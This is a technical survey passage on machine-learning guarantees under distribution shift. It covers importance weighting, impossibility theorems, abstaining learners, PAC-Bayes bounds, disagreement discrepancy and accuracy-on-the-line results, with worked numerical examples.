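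Fixing one model also makes the computation easier. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) proves that computing the full discrepancy is hard in general, but gives efficient tests for a version that compares one trained classifier with a set of alternatives. Under assumptions about the training inputs, these tests work for simple families such as halfspaces (classifiers that split the space with a flat boundary), but no comparable tests exist for large networks.

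### Reweighting the source

If the source has too few examples of some kind, we can count those examples more heavily. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each source example by the density ratio w(x) = T(x)/S(x). In the mailbox example, messages from colleagues get a weight of 1/3, invoices 1 and family mail 3. School notices never occur in the source, so their density ratio is infinite and no weight can make up for their absence. If the labelling rule hasn't changed, the weighted loss is correct on average because S(x) × w(x) = T(x).

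It is also noisier than an ordinary average, since a few heavily weighted examples can dominate it. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, measure how much. For one fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1, m examples and a largest weight W, the weighted average is within

W × √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

of the true target risk with probability at least 1 − δ. A largest weight of 10 therefore makes the margin ten times as wide, and getting the original precision back takes a hundred times as many examples. Their second bound mostly depends on the average of w² over the source, which can be far smaller than W². With 10,000 examples, W = 10, an average w² of 2 and 95% confidence, the first margin is 0.14. The second is 0.04, although it only limits how far the weighted average can understate the risk.

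The average of w² is the better guide when the weights have no maximum, which can happen even when the two distributions are almost the same. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, gives the example of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 0.05. Their density ratio grows without limit in the far tail, but the average of w² is only about 1.0025 because the huge weights are so rare.

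Importance weighting can fail when the source is much narrower than the target. For normal distributions, Cortes and colleagues show that the average of w² is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In a simulation with a ratio of 0.75, learning with importance weights succeeded fairly quickly. With a ratio of 0.3, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples. Practitioners often cap the largest weights, but with the ratio of 0.75, capping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) still describe unbounded weights, with possibly infinite variance, as likely for continuous data.

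Contamination is a much easier case. Because M contains (1 − α)C, the density ratio C/M never exceeds 1/(1 − α), which is 1.11 at 10% noise. If noise and clean text never overlap, the weight is 1/(1 − α) on clean text and 0 on noise, and importance weighting amounts to deleting the noise. The limit on the ratio also gives a bound for any loss that is never negative:

R(h; C) ≤ R(h; M)/(1 − α)

A model with 6% error on a mixture with 10% noise has at most 6.7% error on clean data, whereas the TV bound allows 16%. The tighter bound needs neither λ nor a maximum loss, but it is loose for language models because their loss on the mixture includes a large loss on the noise. For the model with a loss of 3 nats on clean text and 3.39 on a mixture with 5% random tokens, it limits the clean-text loss to 3.57 nats. The bound also can't be used to estimate how well a model trained on clean text would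 have done.

Reweighting can increase the target error when the labelling rule does change. In another example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, with numbers added here, the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have positive labels except between 0.7 and 0.9. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Among threshold classifiers, ordinary training picks a cut-off of 0.7, which has 10% source error and labels every target input negative. Reweighting ignores everything below 0.9 and picks a cut-off of 1, which labels every target input positive. This cuts the target error from 100% to 0 if the target labels are positive, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are negative, and the learner sees the same data in both cases. In the second case, reweighting matches the input distributions but raises λ from 0.1 to 1. Stavropoulos also gives this danger as a reason to leave the training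 distribution unchanged.

### Wasserstein distance

Unlike TV and the divergences above, the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the inputs are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the grid's 2,000 points are spaced evenly between 0 and 1, each odd point is 1/2,000 from an even one, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.0005.

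It gives a bound if the loss is smooth, in the sense that moving an example by a distance r changes the loss by at most K × r. Pair the examples in the cheapest way, and the two losses in each pair differ by at most K times the distance between them. Averaging over pairs gives

|R(h; T) − R(h; S)| ≤ K × Wasserstein distance

The smoothness has to hold for the labels as well as for the model. The error of a threshold classifier breaks this condition because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off. Text also causes problems, because inserting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but barely moves the sentence by most distance measures. For a noisy corpus, the distance is α times the distance from clean text to noise, so noise that is less like clean text makes this bound worse but leaves the TV limit of α unchanged.

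### Making the two distributions look alike

A neural network turns its input into internal features before classifying it. This suggests training the features so that no classifier can distinguish source from target, while keeping the source error low, which would make both measurable terms of the HΔH bound small. Domain-adversarial networks do this by training the features against a second network that predicts whether each input came from the source or the target.

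Zhao and colleagues constructed a case where this fails completely. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and are positive above −½. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and are positive below 1½. A classifier that labels inputs between −½ and 1½ as positive is perfect on both, so λ is 0. Suppose the feature is x + 1 for source inputs and x − 1 for target inputs. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly, but the positive half is the upper one for the source and the lower one for the target. Any classifier that uses only the feature is right on one distribution exactly where it is wrong on the other, so its two errors add up to 1. Matching the features therefore raises λ from 0 to 1, and lowering the source error now raises the target error by the same amount.

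The same thing happens in a milder form whenever the two distributions have different shares of each label. Suppose that 20% of source examples and 60% of target examples are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both, the classifier must label the same share of examples positive in both. Whatever that share is, its error rates on source and target add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in general, this total is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions, a symmetric variant of KL that ranges from 0 to 1. In this example their lower limit is only 6%, and they note that it isn't always the tightest. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

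The two labelling rules may be compatible on the original inputs, but features that discard the difference between domains can make them incompatible without any visible sign. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise warns that learning such features may introduce an unobservable error.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in real networks. They trained domain-adversarial models to transfer digit recognition between three datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers, in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline fits the theorem, though overtraining alone could look similar. They saw the same pattern in further runs with more powerful networks on deliberately unbalanced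 datasets.

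## What can be guaranteed when test inputs lie outside the training data?

School notices make up 20% of home e-mail and never arrive at the office. If all home e-mail were of kinds that never arrive at the office, the source and target supports would be disjoint, and most of the tools described so far would fail. The TV distance would be 1, so the TV bound would allow any error rate. The density ratio would be infinite on every home e-mail and zero on every office e-mail, so importance weighting would give every training example zero weight.

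Adding noise to a corpus never puts test inputs outside the training data, but this problem is common in other settings. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath discuss a standard test in which a model learns handwritten digits from plain images (the MNIST dataset) and must then read digits laid over colour photographs (MNIST-M). Full-colour pictures have zero probability under MNIST.

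### Two labellings that fit the same training data

Let A be a region of inputs that has probability p under the target and 0 under the source. Take two labelling rules, f and g, that agree everywhere outside A and give opposite labels everywhere inside it. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Neither contains a label from A, so the learner sees the same data whichever rule is correct. Whatever classifier it produces, each input in A is misclassified under exactly one of the two rules. Therefore

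(target error under f) + (target error under g) ≥ p

and at least one of the two errors is p/2 or more. Tossing coins doesn't help, because the inequality holds for every outcome of the tosses and so also on average.

For school notices, p is 0.2, so any learner has an expected error of at least 10% on home mail under one of the two rules, however many office e-mails it trained on. This lower bound can't be raised, because a learner that gets all other mail right and tosses a fair coin for each school notice has an expected error of exactly 10% under both rules. Covariate shift holds under both rules, as it did for the odd and even points in the previous section.

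The worst case gets worse as the number of possible labels, k, grows. There are k rules that each give a single label to all of A. A classifier can match only one of them on each input in A, so its worst-case error is at least p(1 − 1/k). For the log loss, the safest choice is to give all k labels equal probability, which results in a loss of ln k nats on each example in A.

The argument depends on both rules being possible. A guarantee therefore requires either making an assumption that excludes one of them or allowing the learner not to answer.

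### The impossibility theorems

A small joint error λ might seem to be enough of an assumption, since it means that one classifier in the class does well on both distributions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that it isn't, even under covariate shift. Their construction changes one detail of the reweighting example in the previous section. Here it is with numbers added:

- The source puts 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 0.9, with positive labels up to 0.7 and negative labels from there to 0.9.
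- Between 0.9 and 1 there is a fine grid of numbered points. The source puts its other 10% on the odd points, all with positive labels.
- The target puts all its probability on the even points of that grid.
- Under rule f every even point is positive, and under rule g every even point is negative.

The hypothesis class again contains the threshold classifiers. If f is correct, a cut-off of 1 has no target error and 20% source error. If g is correct, a cut-off of 0.7 has no target error and 10% source error, all of it on the odd points. So λ is at most 0.2 in both cases, and shortening the two stretches at the end of the line brings λ arbitrarily close to 0. But the source never covers the even points, so p is 1 and any classifier misclassifies at least half the target under one of the rules.

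For every learning algorithm and every sample size, the theorem shows that under one of the two rules, the target error is at least 50% with probability at least 50%. The HΔH-divergence does reflect this mismatch, because the interval from 0.9 to 1 has probability 1 under the target distribution and 0.1 under the source distribution.

Their other theorem shows that covariate shift and a small divergence together aren't enough either, as the odd and even points in the previous section illustrate. A small λ and a small divergence together are enough, whether or not covariate shift holds.

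Real data does not alternate between odd and even points, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that the difficulty would remain even if the supports overlapped. The source could give every missing point a tiny probability without changing the outcome, because a sample of realistic size would almost never include one.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, go further and let the source cover the target generously. Every target input has at least half as much probability under the source, the labelling rule stays the same, and the learner knows a very simple class (VC dimension 1) that contains a perfect classifier for the target. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the result. With |X| possible inputs, no algorithm can promise an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the number of source and target examples together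 is below

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × |X|).

For a trillion possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 775,000 examples.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a random half of all inputs in X is positive, the source distribution is uniform over X, and the target distribution is uniform over either the positive half or the negative half. One of the two constant classifiers is then perfect on the target. To tell which one, the learner needs an input that occurs in both samples, because its source label reveals which half the target covers. By the birthday paradox, a shared input becomes likely once each sample has roughly √|X| inputs.

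Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which samples of almost this size are enough. Most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easy to collect. But there are far more than a trillion possible text inputs. Even if the training distribution covers every prompt a user could type, the training sample doesn't, so nearly every long prompt is new to the model.

### A vacuous bound does not predict failure

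On the colour digits, the ten-label version of the p/2 argument gives a worst-case error of 90%, which is no better than guessing. Johansson and colleagues report that earlier researchers reached more than 55% accuracy after training on the plain digits alone, more than 80% after adding unlabelled colour images, and more than 95% with labelled ones. The networks did far better than the bound because the colour images didn't have worst-case labels. A 7 on top of a photograph is still a 7, and some of what a network learns about plain 7s still applies.

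A vacuous bound therefore means that its assumptions permit a very high error, not that such an error is expected. Good performance on one such shift also does not guarantee good performance on the next. Johansson and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are points in a square and the correct label is positive in the upper half. The source covers only the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target covers the other two. The rules "positive if in the upper half" and "positive if in the left half" both label every source point correctly, but on the target the first has no error and the second is always wrong. Nothing in the labelled source data or the unlabelled target data favours either rule.

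### Paying only for the uncovered part

If the source covers most of the target, we can reweight the covered part and assume the worst about the rest. Johansson and colleagues choose a cut-off and treat an input as covered if its source probability is at least that high. For a loss between 0 and B, and under covariate shift, their bound is

R(h; T) ≤ (reweighted source risk) + B × (uncovered excess)

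Covered inputs are weighted by their density ratio, and the others keep a weight of 1. The uncovered excess is the sum of T(x) − S(x) over inputs that fall below the cut-off and are more probable under the target.

The earlier spam filter has a 22.4% error at home, including 10 percentage points from school notices. With a cut-off of 0.05, only school notices are uncovered. The reweighted source risk is the remaining 12.4% and the uncovered excess is 20%, so the bound on error at home is 32.4%, compared with 47.2% for the TV bound. Raising the cut-off to 0.2 also leaves family mail uncovered. No weight then exceeds 1, which makes the estimate from a finite sample steadier, but the bound rises to 46.4%.

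This bound has no λ term, and it is exact when source and target are identical. It can also rank shifts more sensibly than a distance between distributions does. Johansson and colleagues construct one problem in which the source covers the whole target and another in which it doesn't. The maximum mean discrepancy, a widely used distance, is larger for the first problem, even though that is the one where reliable estimates are possible. Their measure of missing coverage is 0 for the first problem and 0.33 for the second.

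When the training and target distributions have disjoint supports, the bound is as vacuous as the TV bound, because the training distribution covers none of the target. A second version replaces B with an assumption about how the loss can vary from one input to another. Both versions also need a term for the unobservable error that learned features can introduce.

### Assuming that similar inputs have similar labels

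Suppose that any two inputs with different labels are at least a distance D apart, and that every target input has a training example closer than D. Copying the label of the nearest training example is then always correct, even if no target input occurred in training. Together, these assumptions exclude rule g in the construction above, because g makes every even point negative while its odd neighbours are positive.

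Ben-David calls the strict form of this assumption unrealistically optimistic because it requires the classes to form well-separated clusters. A weaker form requires only that the boundaries between classes mostly run through regions where inputs are rare. Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner proved a guarantee for nearest-neighbour classification under this weaker form. The guarantee also requires covariate shift, and the source probability of every region in a chosen family must be at least a fixed fraction of its target probability.

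The expected target error is at most twice the lowest achievable error, plus a term for inputs near a boundary and a term that shrinks with the number of training examples m. For inputs with d dimensions, the last term shrinks only at the rate m^(−1/(d+1)), so halving it takes 4 times as much data in one dimension and 2,048 times as much in ten. For photographs, which have thousands of dimensions, it shrinks too slowly for the bound to be useful.

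### Classes that extrapolate

A restricted hypothesis class can also exclude the troublesome rule. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example with two spheres of different sizes around the same centre. Source inputs are spread evenly over one sphere and target inputs over the other, so the supports are disjoint and the TV is 1. The classifiers are flat boundaries through the centre, and one of them labels both spheres correctly. Each classifier's output depends only on an input's direction from the centre, not its distance, so a classifier that is wrong on 3% of the small sphere is wrong on exactly 3% of the large one.

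Hanneke and Kpotufe measure how well a class extrapolates with a transfer exponent ρ. Here, excess error means a classifier's error minus the lowest error in the class on the same distribution. The exponent is a number for which every classifier in the class satisfies

(target excess error)^ρ ≤ C × (source excess error)

for some constant C. In the example of the spheres, ρ and C are both 1. If ρ is 2 and C is 1, a source excess of 1% permits a target excess of 10%, and getting the target excess down to 1% requires a source excess of 0.01%. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) translates this into sample sizes: n source examples are worth roughly n^(1/ρ) target examples. With ρ = 2, a million source examples are worth about a thousand from the target.

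The bounds in the previous sections add to the source error a distance that does not shrink with more data. Suppose the source is uniform between 0 and 2, the target is uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct threshold is ½. A classifier with its threshold at 1 has 25% source error and 50% target error, so a bound that adds the largest difference between the two errors over all thresholds can never be below 25%. But no threshold's target error is more than twice its source error, so the exponent is 1 and the target error falls to zero as source data accumulate.

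The exponent also depends on the direction of transfer. If source inputs are rare near the correct threshold and target inputs are common there, the source data leave the threshold's location uncertain, and small errors in it affect many target inputs. Swapping source and target makes the problem easier, but any symmetric distance between them stays the same.

The theory needs two main assumptions. The best source classifier must also be the best on the target (otherwise its excess target error is added to the bound), and a noise condition must limit how often a classifier with nearly optimal error can disagree with the best one. Under these assumptions, Hanneke and Kpotufe prove upper and lower bounds on the error that match up to logarithmic factors. If some target labels are available, the best achievable rate is the better of the rates that the source data and the target data would give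 separately. Their algorithm achieves this rate without knowing ρ by picking the classifier with the lowest source error among those that the target labels don't rule out.

All this relies on the class of rules being small. A large neural network can represent "upper half", "left half" and many other rules that agree on the training data, so no finite ρ exists for the full class. Proving any guarantee would require showing which of those rules training selects.

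### Permission to abstain

We can let a model decline to answer instead of assuming that it extrapolates correctly. Suppose a learner must find an interval on the number line. Its positive examples lie between 3 and 7, and its negative examples lie below 2 and above 9. One end of the interval must be between 2 and 3 and the other between 7 and 9, so the learner abstains in those two ranges. It can safely label 50 negative, even if 50 is far outside the training data, because every interval that fits the examples excludes it.

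Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turn this idea into an algorithm called Rejectron for any class with a finite VC dimension. It assumes that the correct rule belongs to the class and doesn't change. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled source examples.
2. Search the class for a classifier that agrees with h on the source examples and disagrees with it on as many of the unlabelled target inputs as possible.
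3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on what remains, until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the target inputs.

The correct rule is one of the candidates in step 2, because h makes no errors on the source examples. If h were still wrong on more than ε of the target inputs, the search would have found the correct rule or a candidate that disagreed with h even more, and the algorithm wouldn't have stopped. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic in the previous section uses a similar search, but only to estimate the error.

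With VC dimension 10 and a million examples each from source and target, the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues guarantees with 95% confidence that the classifier accepts and misclassifies at most about 7% of target inputs and rejects at most about 3.4% of source inputs. These limits shrink like √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n the number of examples, whereas the error bound for ordinary learning without a shift shrinks like d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes of classifiers. If even the best classifier has an error of η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below a constant times √η.

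The theorem limits rejections only on the source because no limit holds on the target in general. If the target looks nothing like the source, it may be right to reject every target input. The share of target inputs rejected is at most the share of source inputs rejected plus the TV, but this bound is again vacuous when the supports are disjoint. The density ratio sometimes gives a tighter bound. For example, if a filter rejects 1% of office mail, the TV bound allows it to reject up to 41% of home mail. But suppose that, apart from school notices, no kind of mail is more than three times as common at home as at the office. Rejected school notices then make up at most 20% of home mail and other rejected mail at most 3%, for a total of at most 23%.

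The unlabelled target inputs are essential because someone who finds a single error in a fixed classifier can submit that input repeatedly, and the repetition is visible only in the test data. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with proving that such inputs are necessary. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. A variant of the algorithm that needs no labels rejected mostly capitals and was accurate on the letters it accepted.

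### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron relies on finding the classifier with the fewest errors, which is intractable even for simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) avoids this by making one decision about the whole test set. The learner either rejects the set or returns a classifier with a guaranteed low target error. The definition requires the learner to accept with high probability when source and target inputs have the same distribution, which prevents it from always rejecting.

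One method compares the averages, variances and higher moments of the target inputs with those of the source, up to some degree k. If they differ noticeably, it rejects the target data. Otherwise, it fits the best polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the label. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same on two distributions whose moments match. The method also requires that the correct rule lie between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on the source.

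The guarantee holds for any target inputs, but the source inputs must follow a known, convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. When no classifier in the class is perfect, the guaranteed error is a multiple of λ plus a small tolerance. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. For some classes, including convex sets, certifying the result takes far longer than learning without a shift.

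Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that efficient learning requires the assumption about the source. With arbitrary source distributions, rejecting whole test sets is computationally as hard as rejecting individual inputs. A learner that rejects a test set has detected some difference between source and target. Their method repeats this on smaller and smaller regions to find those that consist mostly of target inputs, and rejects only those regions. Because of this equivalence, even flat boundaries are hard to learn when the learner may reject whole test sets, unless a long-standing open problem in learning theory has an efficient solution. The difficulty disappears if the learner may ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

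Stavropoulos gives the first general account of how much data such learners need when no classifier is perfect. The amount depends on the class's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the class can fit random labels. Stavropoulos also proves that, for flat boundaries and Gaussian training inputs, the running time of a broad family of algorithms must grow at least as fast as the number of dimensions raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted excess error.

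The requirement to accept is too weak to be useful for a noisy corpus, because the mixture M and the clean distribution C are never identical. A learner could reject clean test text every time and still satisfy the definition. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies tolerant learners, which must also accept small shifts. Rejecting individual inputs is safer here too, because clean text is at most 1/(1 − α) times as probable under C as under M. For example, if 10% of the mixture is noise (α = 0.1), a classifier that rejects 1% of the mixture rejects at most 1.1% of clean text.

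## How close do the bounds come to the error of real networks?

Researchers who prove a bound for shifted data rarely compute it for a trained network. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) reviews 25 published bounds and reports that none was computed in full in the paper that presented it.

Breitholtz and Johansson sorted the bounds by whether someone without target labels could estimate every term, and by whether a computer could calculate the bound for a neural network. Of the 25 bounds, 22 contain a term that depends on target labels, usually some version of the joint error λ. Many also take a maximum over the whole hypothesis class, which is intractable for a large network. Only three bounds can be estimated without target labels, assuming covariate shift and overlap (every target input lies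 in the source support). One of them is the importance-weighting bound of Cortes and colleagues.

A usable bound also needs a finite-sample term, because nobody knows the source risk exactly. In the classical bounds this term grows with the VC dimension, which for common network designs grows faster than the number of weights. If a network has more weights than training examples, the term alone can exceed 1. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore adapt the bounds to the PAC-Bayes framework.

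### PAC-Bayes bounds for shifted data

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomly drawn network. We start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the network's weights. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior, and the bound limits the average risk of networks drawn from it. For a loss between 0 and 1, m examples and no shift, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

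average risk ≤ (1/γ) × average empirical risk + (KL(posterior‖prior) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

Here γ is any number between 0 and 1 that we fix in advance. The bound depends on the KL divergence, which measures how far training moved the distribution. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula.

If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². An example is a network with 60,000 weights, σ = 0.03, 10,000 examples, γ = ½ and δ = 0.05. If training moves every weight by 0.05, the KL divergence is about 83,000 nats and the last term is about 17, so the bound is useless because the risk can't exceed 1. If every weight moves by only 0.001, the KL divergence is 33 nats and the last term is 0.007.

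The prior therefore has to be close to the final weights. It may depend on data, as long as we evaluate the bound only on examples that weren't used to choose it. Breitholtz and Johansson trained each network for one pass over part of the source data, often 30%, and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then continued training on all the source data, centred the posterior on the new weights, and evaluated the bound on the examples they hadn't used for the prior.

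They added importance weights to cover a shift. The weighted loss can be as large as the largest density ratio W, so the last term of the bound also grows by a factor of W.

### Two image tasks

Breitholtz and Johansson built both tasks so that overlap was certain and they knew the density ratios. In the first, the network has to decide whether a digit is below five, using the plain MNIST digits and the colour MNIST-M digits from the previous section. In the source, 1/12 of the zeros are in colour, 2/12 of the ones, and so on up to 10/12 of the nines. The remaining images make up the target. Coloured zeros are therefore 11 times as common in the target as in the source, which is the largest density ratio.

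In the second task, the network has to recognise chest X-rays with the label "No Finding". The images come from two collections. The source contains all of one collection and 20% of the other, 246,072 images in total, and the target is the remaining 89,696 images. The largest density ratio is again about 11.

They computed four bounds, two of them from earlier work by Germain and colleagues:

| Bound | How it accounts for the shift | Main weakness |
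|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds the change in how often two random networks disagree | Another of its terms needs target labels |
| Multiplicative | Multiplies errors that two random networks share on the source by the largest density ratio | Every such error counts 11 times |
| Importance weighting | Multiplies each source loss by its own density ratio | The finite-sample term counts 11 times |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Adds a distance between the input distributions | The distance is large whatever the model |

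All four bounds were vacuous on both tasks when the priors used no data, but some became tight with data-dependent priors. The additive bound was the lowest overall, but only because Breitholtz and Johansson supplied the target labels it needs. The importance weighting bound was slightly higher and was the tightest one computable without those labels.

It did well because, under these assumptions, the weighted source error equals the target error on average. The shift then only multiplies the finite-sample term by 11, and a good prior keeps that term small. In the example above, 11 × 0.007 is about 0.08, whereas a KL divergence of a few thousand nats would have made the bound vacuous. For a corpus with 10% noise, the largest density ratio is only 1.11, so the shift would barely loosen this kind of bound.

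These conditions were favourable because in practice someone would have to estimate the density ratios, and small mistakes could change the bound a lot. The bounds also rose as training continued, because the weights kept moving away from the prior. The bounds were generally not lowest when target accuracy was best, so they were no use for deciding when to stop training.

### Disagreement discrepancy

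Density ratios are no help when source and target barely overlap. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* avoids them by using a critic, the deliberately disagreeing second model described earlier. The disagreement discrepancy between the trained model h and another labelling h′ is

Δ(h, h′) = P_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − P_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)].

If h′ gives the correct labels, Δ is exactly the increase in h's error from source to target. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that this increase is no larger than Δ(h, c), where c is the critic they find. With n_S source examples and n_T target inputs, the bound is then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

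target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, c) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

where the first two terms on the right are measured on the samples. With 10,000 examples from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 percentage points. Some of their test sets had only 68 images, which raises it to about 19 points.

With unrestricted critics, the bound is vacuous whenever the supports are disjoint, so Rosenfeld and Garg use only linear critics. Their input is either the network's internal features or its logits, which are the scores it gives each class.

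Because one of the two classifiers, h, is fixed, the disagreement discrepancy can't exceed half the HΔH-divergence for the same class, and it can be much smaller. Rosenfeld and Garg give an example where two linear classifiers together separate source from target perfectly, so the divergence is at its maximum. But a linear classifier that agrees with h on the source can disagree with it on only about half the target, which gives an error bound of about 50% instead of 100%.

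They tested the method on 11 image benchmarks, including satellite photographs and tumour slides. These are the results for networks whose training didn't try to match source and target features:

| Method | Average distance from the true error | Cases where the true error stayed within the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
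| Critic on logits, without the finite-sample term | 8.3 points | 75.6% |
| Most accurate earlier estimate | 6.7 points | 30.0% |

The bound on logits failed about as often as δ = 0.01 allows, and it remained informative even when accuracy dropped by as much as 70 points. The earlier estimates, which use the network's own confidence, are closer to the true error on average but usually underestimate it, especially when it is high.

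Some of the bound's advantage comes from being conservative. Rosenfeld and Garg also added a safety margin to the earlier estimates, choosing its size on the other datasets. One estimate was then at least as high as the true error in 94.4% of cases, at an average distance of 14.0 points. This is nearly as good as the bound, but when the estimate was too low, it was off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the critic on logits.

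The critic probably helps less for a noisy corpus. If the allowed critics can separate noise from clean text, the discrepancy can reach α, which is also the TV limit.

### An assumption nearly equal to the conclusion

Δ(h, correct labels) is exactly the increase in error, so the theorem's assumption that it is at most Δ(h, c) amounts to assuming the bound itself, apart from the finite-sample term. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge this.

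The objection is logically correct, and the theorem can't give anyone a new reason to believe the bound. But it restates the claim in a form we can reason about, which is that moving from source to target data raises the model's error by less than it raises the model's disagreement with the worst simple critic. We can use this version to predict where the method should fail. Domain-adversarial training makes source and target features hard to tell apart, which also makes it hard for a critic to behave differently on the two. The critic's discrepancy therefore shrinks, but the true increase in error may not. With such features, the bound on logits held in only 75% of cases.

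The equivalence also lets anyone with target labels check the assumption afterwards. Among shifts with at least 500 test examples, Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm it in 55.7% of cases for critics on features and 25.7% for critics on logits, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false confirmation per case. The other cases were inconclusive. Someone facing a new shift without labels must rely on the method's record on earlier shifts, so the method is closer to a cautious, well-tested estimate than to a guarantee like the TV bound.

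### Accuracy on the line

A bound limits how far apart the source and target errors can be. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked at what the relationship between them actually is. They trained more than 3,000 models, measured each one's accuracy on source and target test sets, and plotted one against the other. For many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a line:

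Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

One of the shifts is from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers later collected in nearly the same way. Across 1,060 models, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in probit-scaled target accuracy. A later study fitted a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287 to this shift, which predict about 84% target accuracy for a model with 95% source accuracy and about 76% for one with 90%. Larger networks, longer training and more source data moved models only along the line. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression followed it.

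The theorems don't predict this pattern. As Miller and colleagues point out, a bound on the difference between source and target accuracy determines target accuracy only if it forces the two to be nearly equal. Here they were clearly different, yet source accuracy predicted target accuracy very well.

The explanation uses a simple model in which the two classes form round, normally distributed clouds. The shift rescales the clouds' spread and the distance between their centres, and pushes the centres in a random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a linear classifier relies on, so the push barely affects accuracy. The line's slope is then the distance factor divided by the spread factor. If the shift multiplies the distance by 0.7 and leaves the spread unchanged, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to about 92%.

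The linear trend fails if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift. A total variation (TV) bound has to hold even against that adversary, which helps explain why it is so far above the error measured in experiments.

Some ordinary shifts also break the linear relation between source and target accuracy. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, models with 95% source accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy on slides from a new hospital. The linear fit was also poor (R² = 0.44) when plain random noise was added to the CIFAR-10 test images, but it was good (R² = 0.93) when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

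### Agreement on the line

Fitting the line to accuracy requires target labels. For neural networks, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, which requires no labels. Agreement followed a line whenever accuracy did, with nearly the same slope and intercept, but not on datasets such as Camelyon17, where accuracy didn't. So we can fit the line to agreement, check whether the fit is good, and use it to convert source accuracy into an estimate of target accuracy.

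On shifts where agreement followed a line, their estimates were off by at most 2 percentage points on average. For CIFAR-10.2, however, the agreement line has a slope of 0.839 while the accuracy line has a slope of 0.768, and a prediction read directly from the agreement line gives about 88% for the model that should reach 84%.

Nobody has proved that the two lines must match. Other model families, such as random forests, often have an agreement line too, but its slope differs from that of their accuracy line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data). Pretraining can change the relationship, though. Miller and colleagues found that pretrained networks followed the usual line on satellite images but a different one on photographs from wildlife cameras.

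### Noisy labels can reverse the line

On a line with a positive slope, anything that improves source accuracy improves target accuracy too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noise in the training labels can reverse this, making the models that are best on the source the worst on the target.

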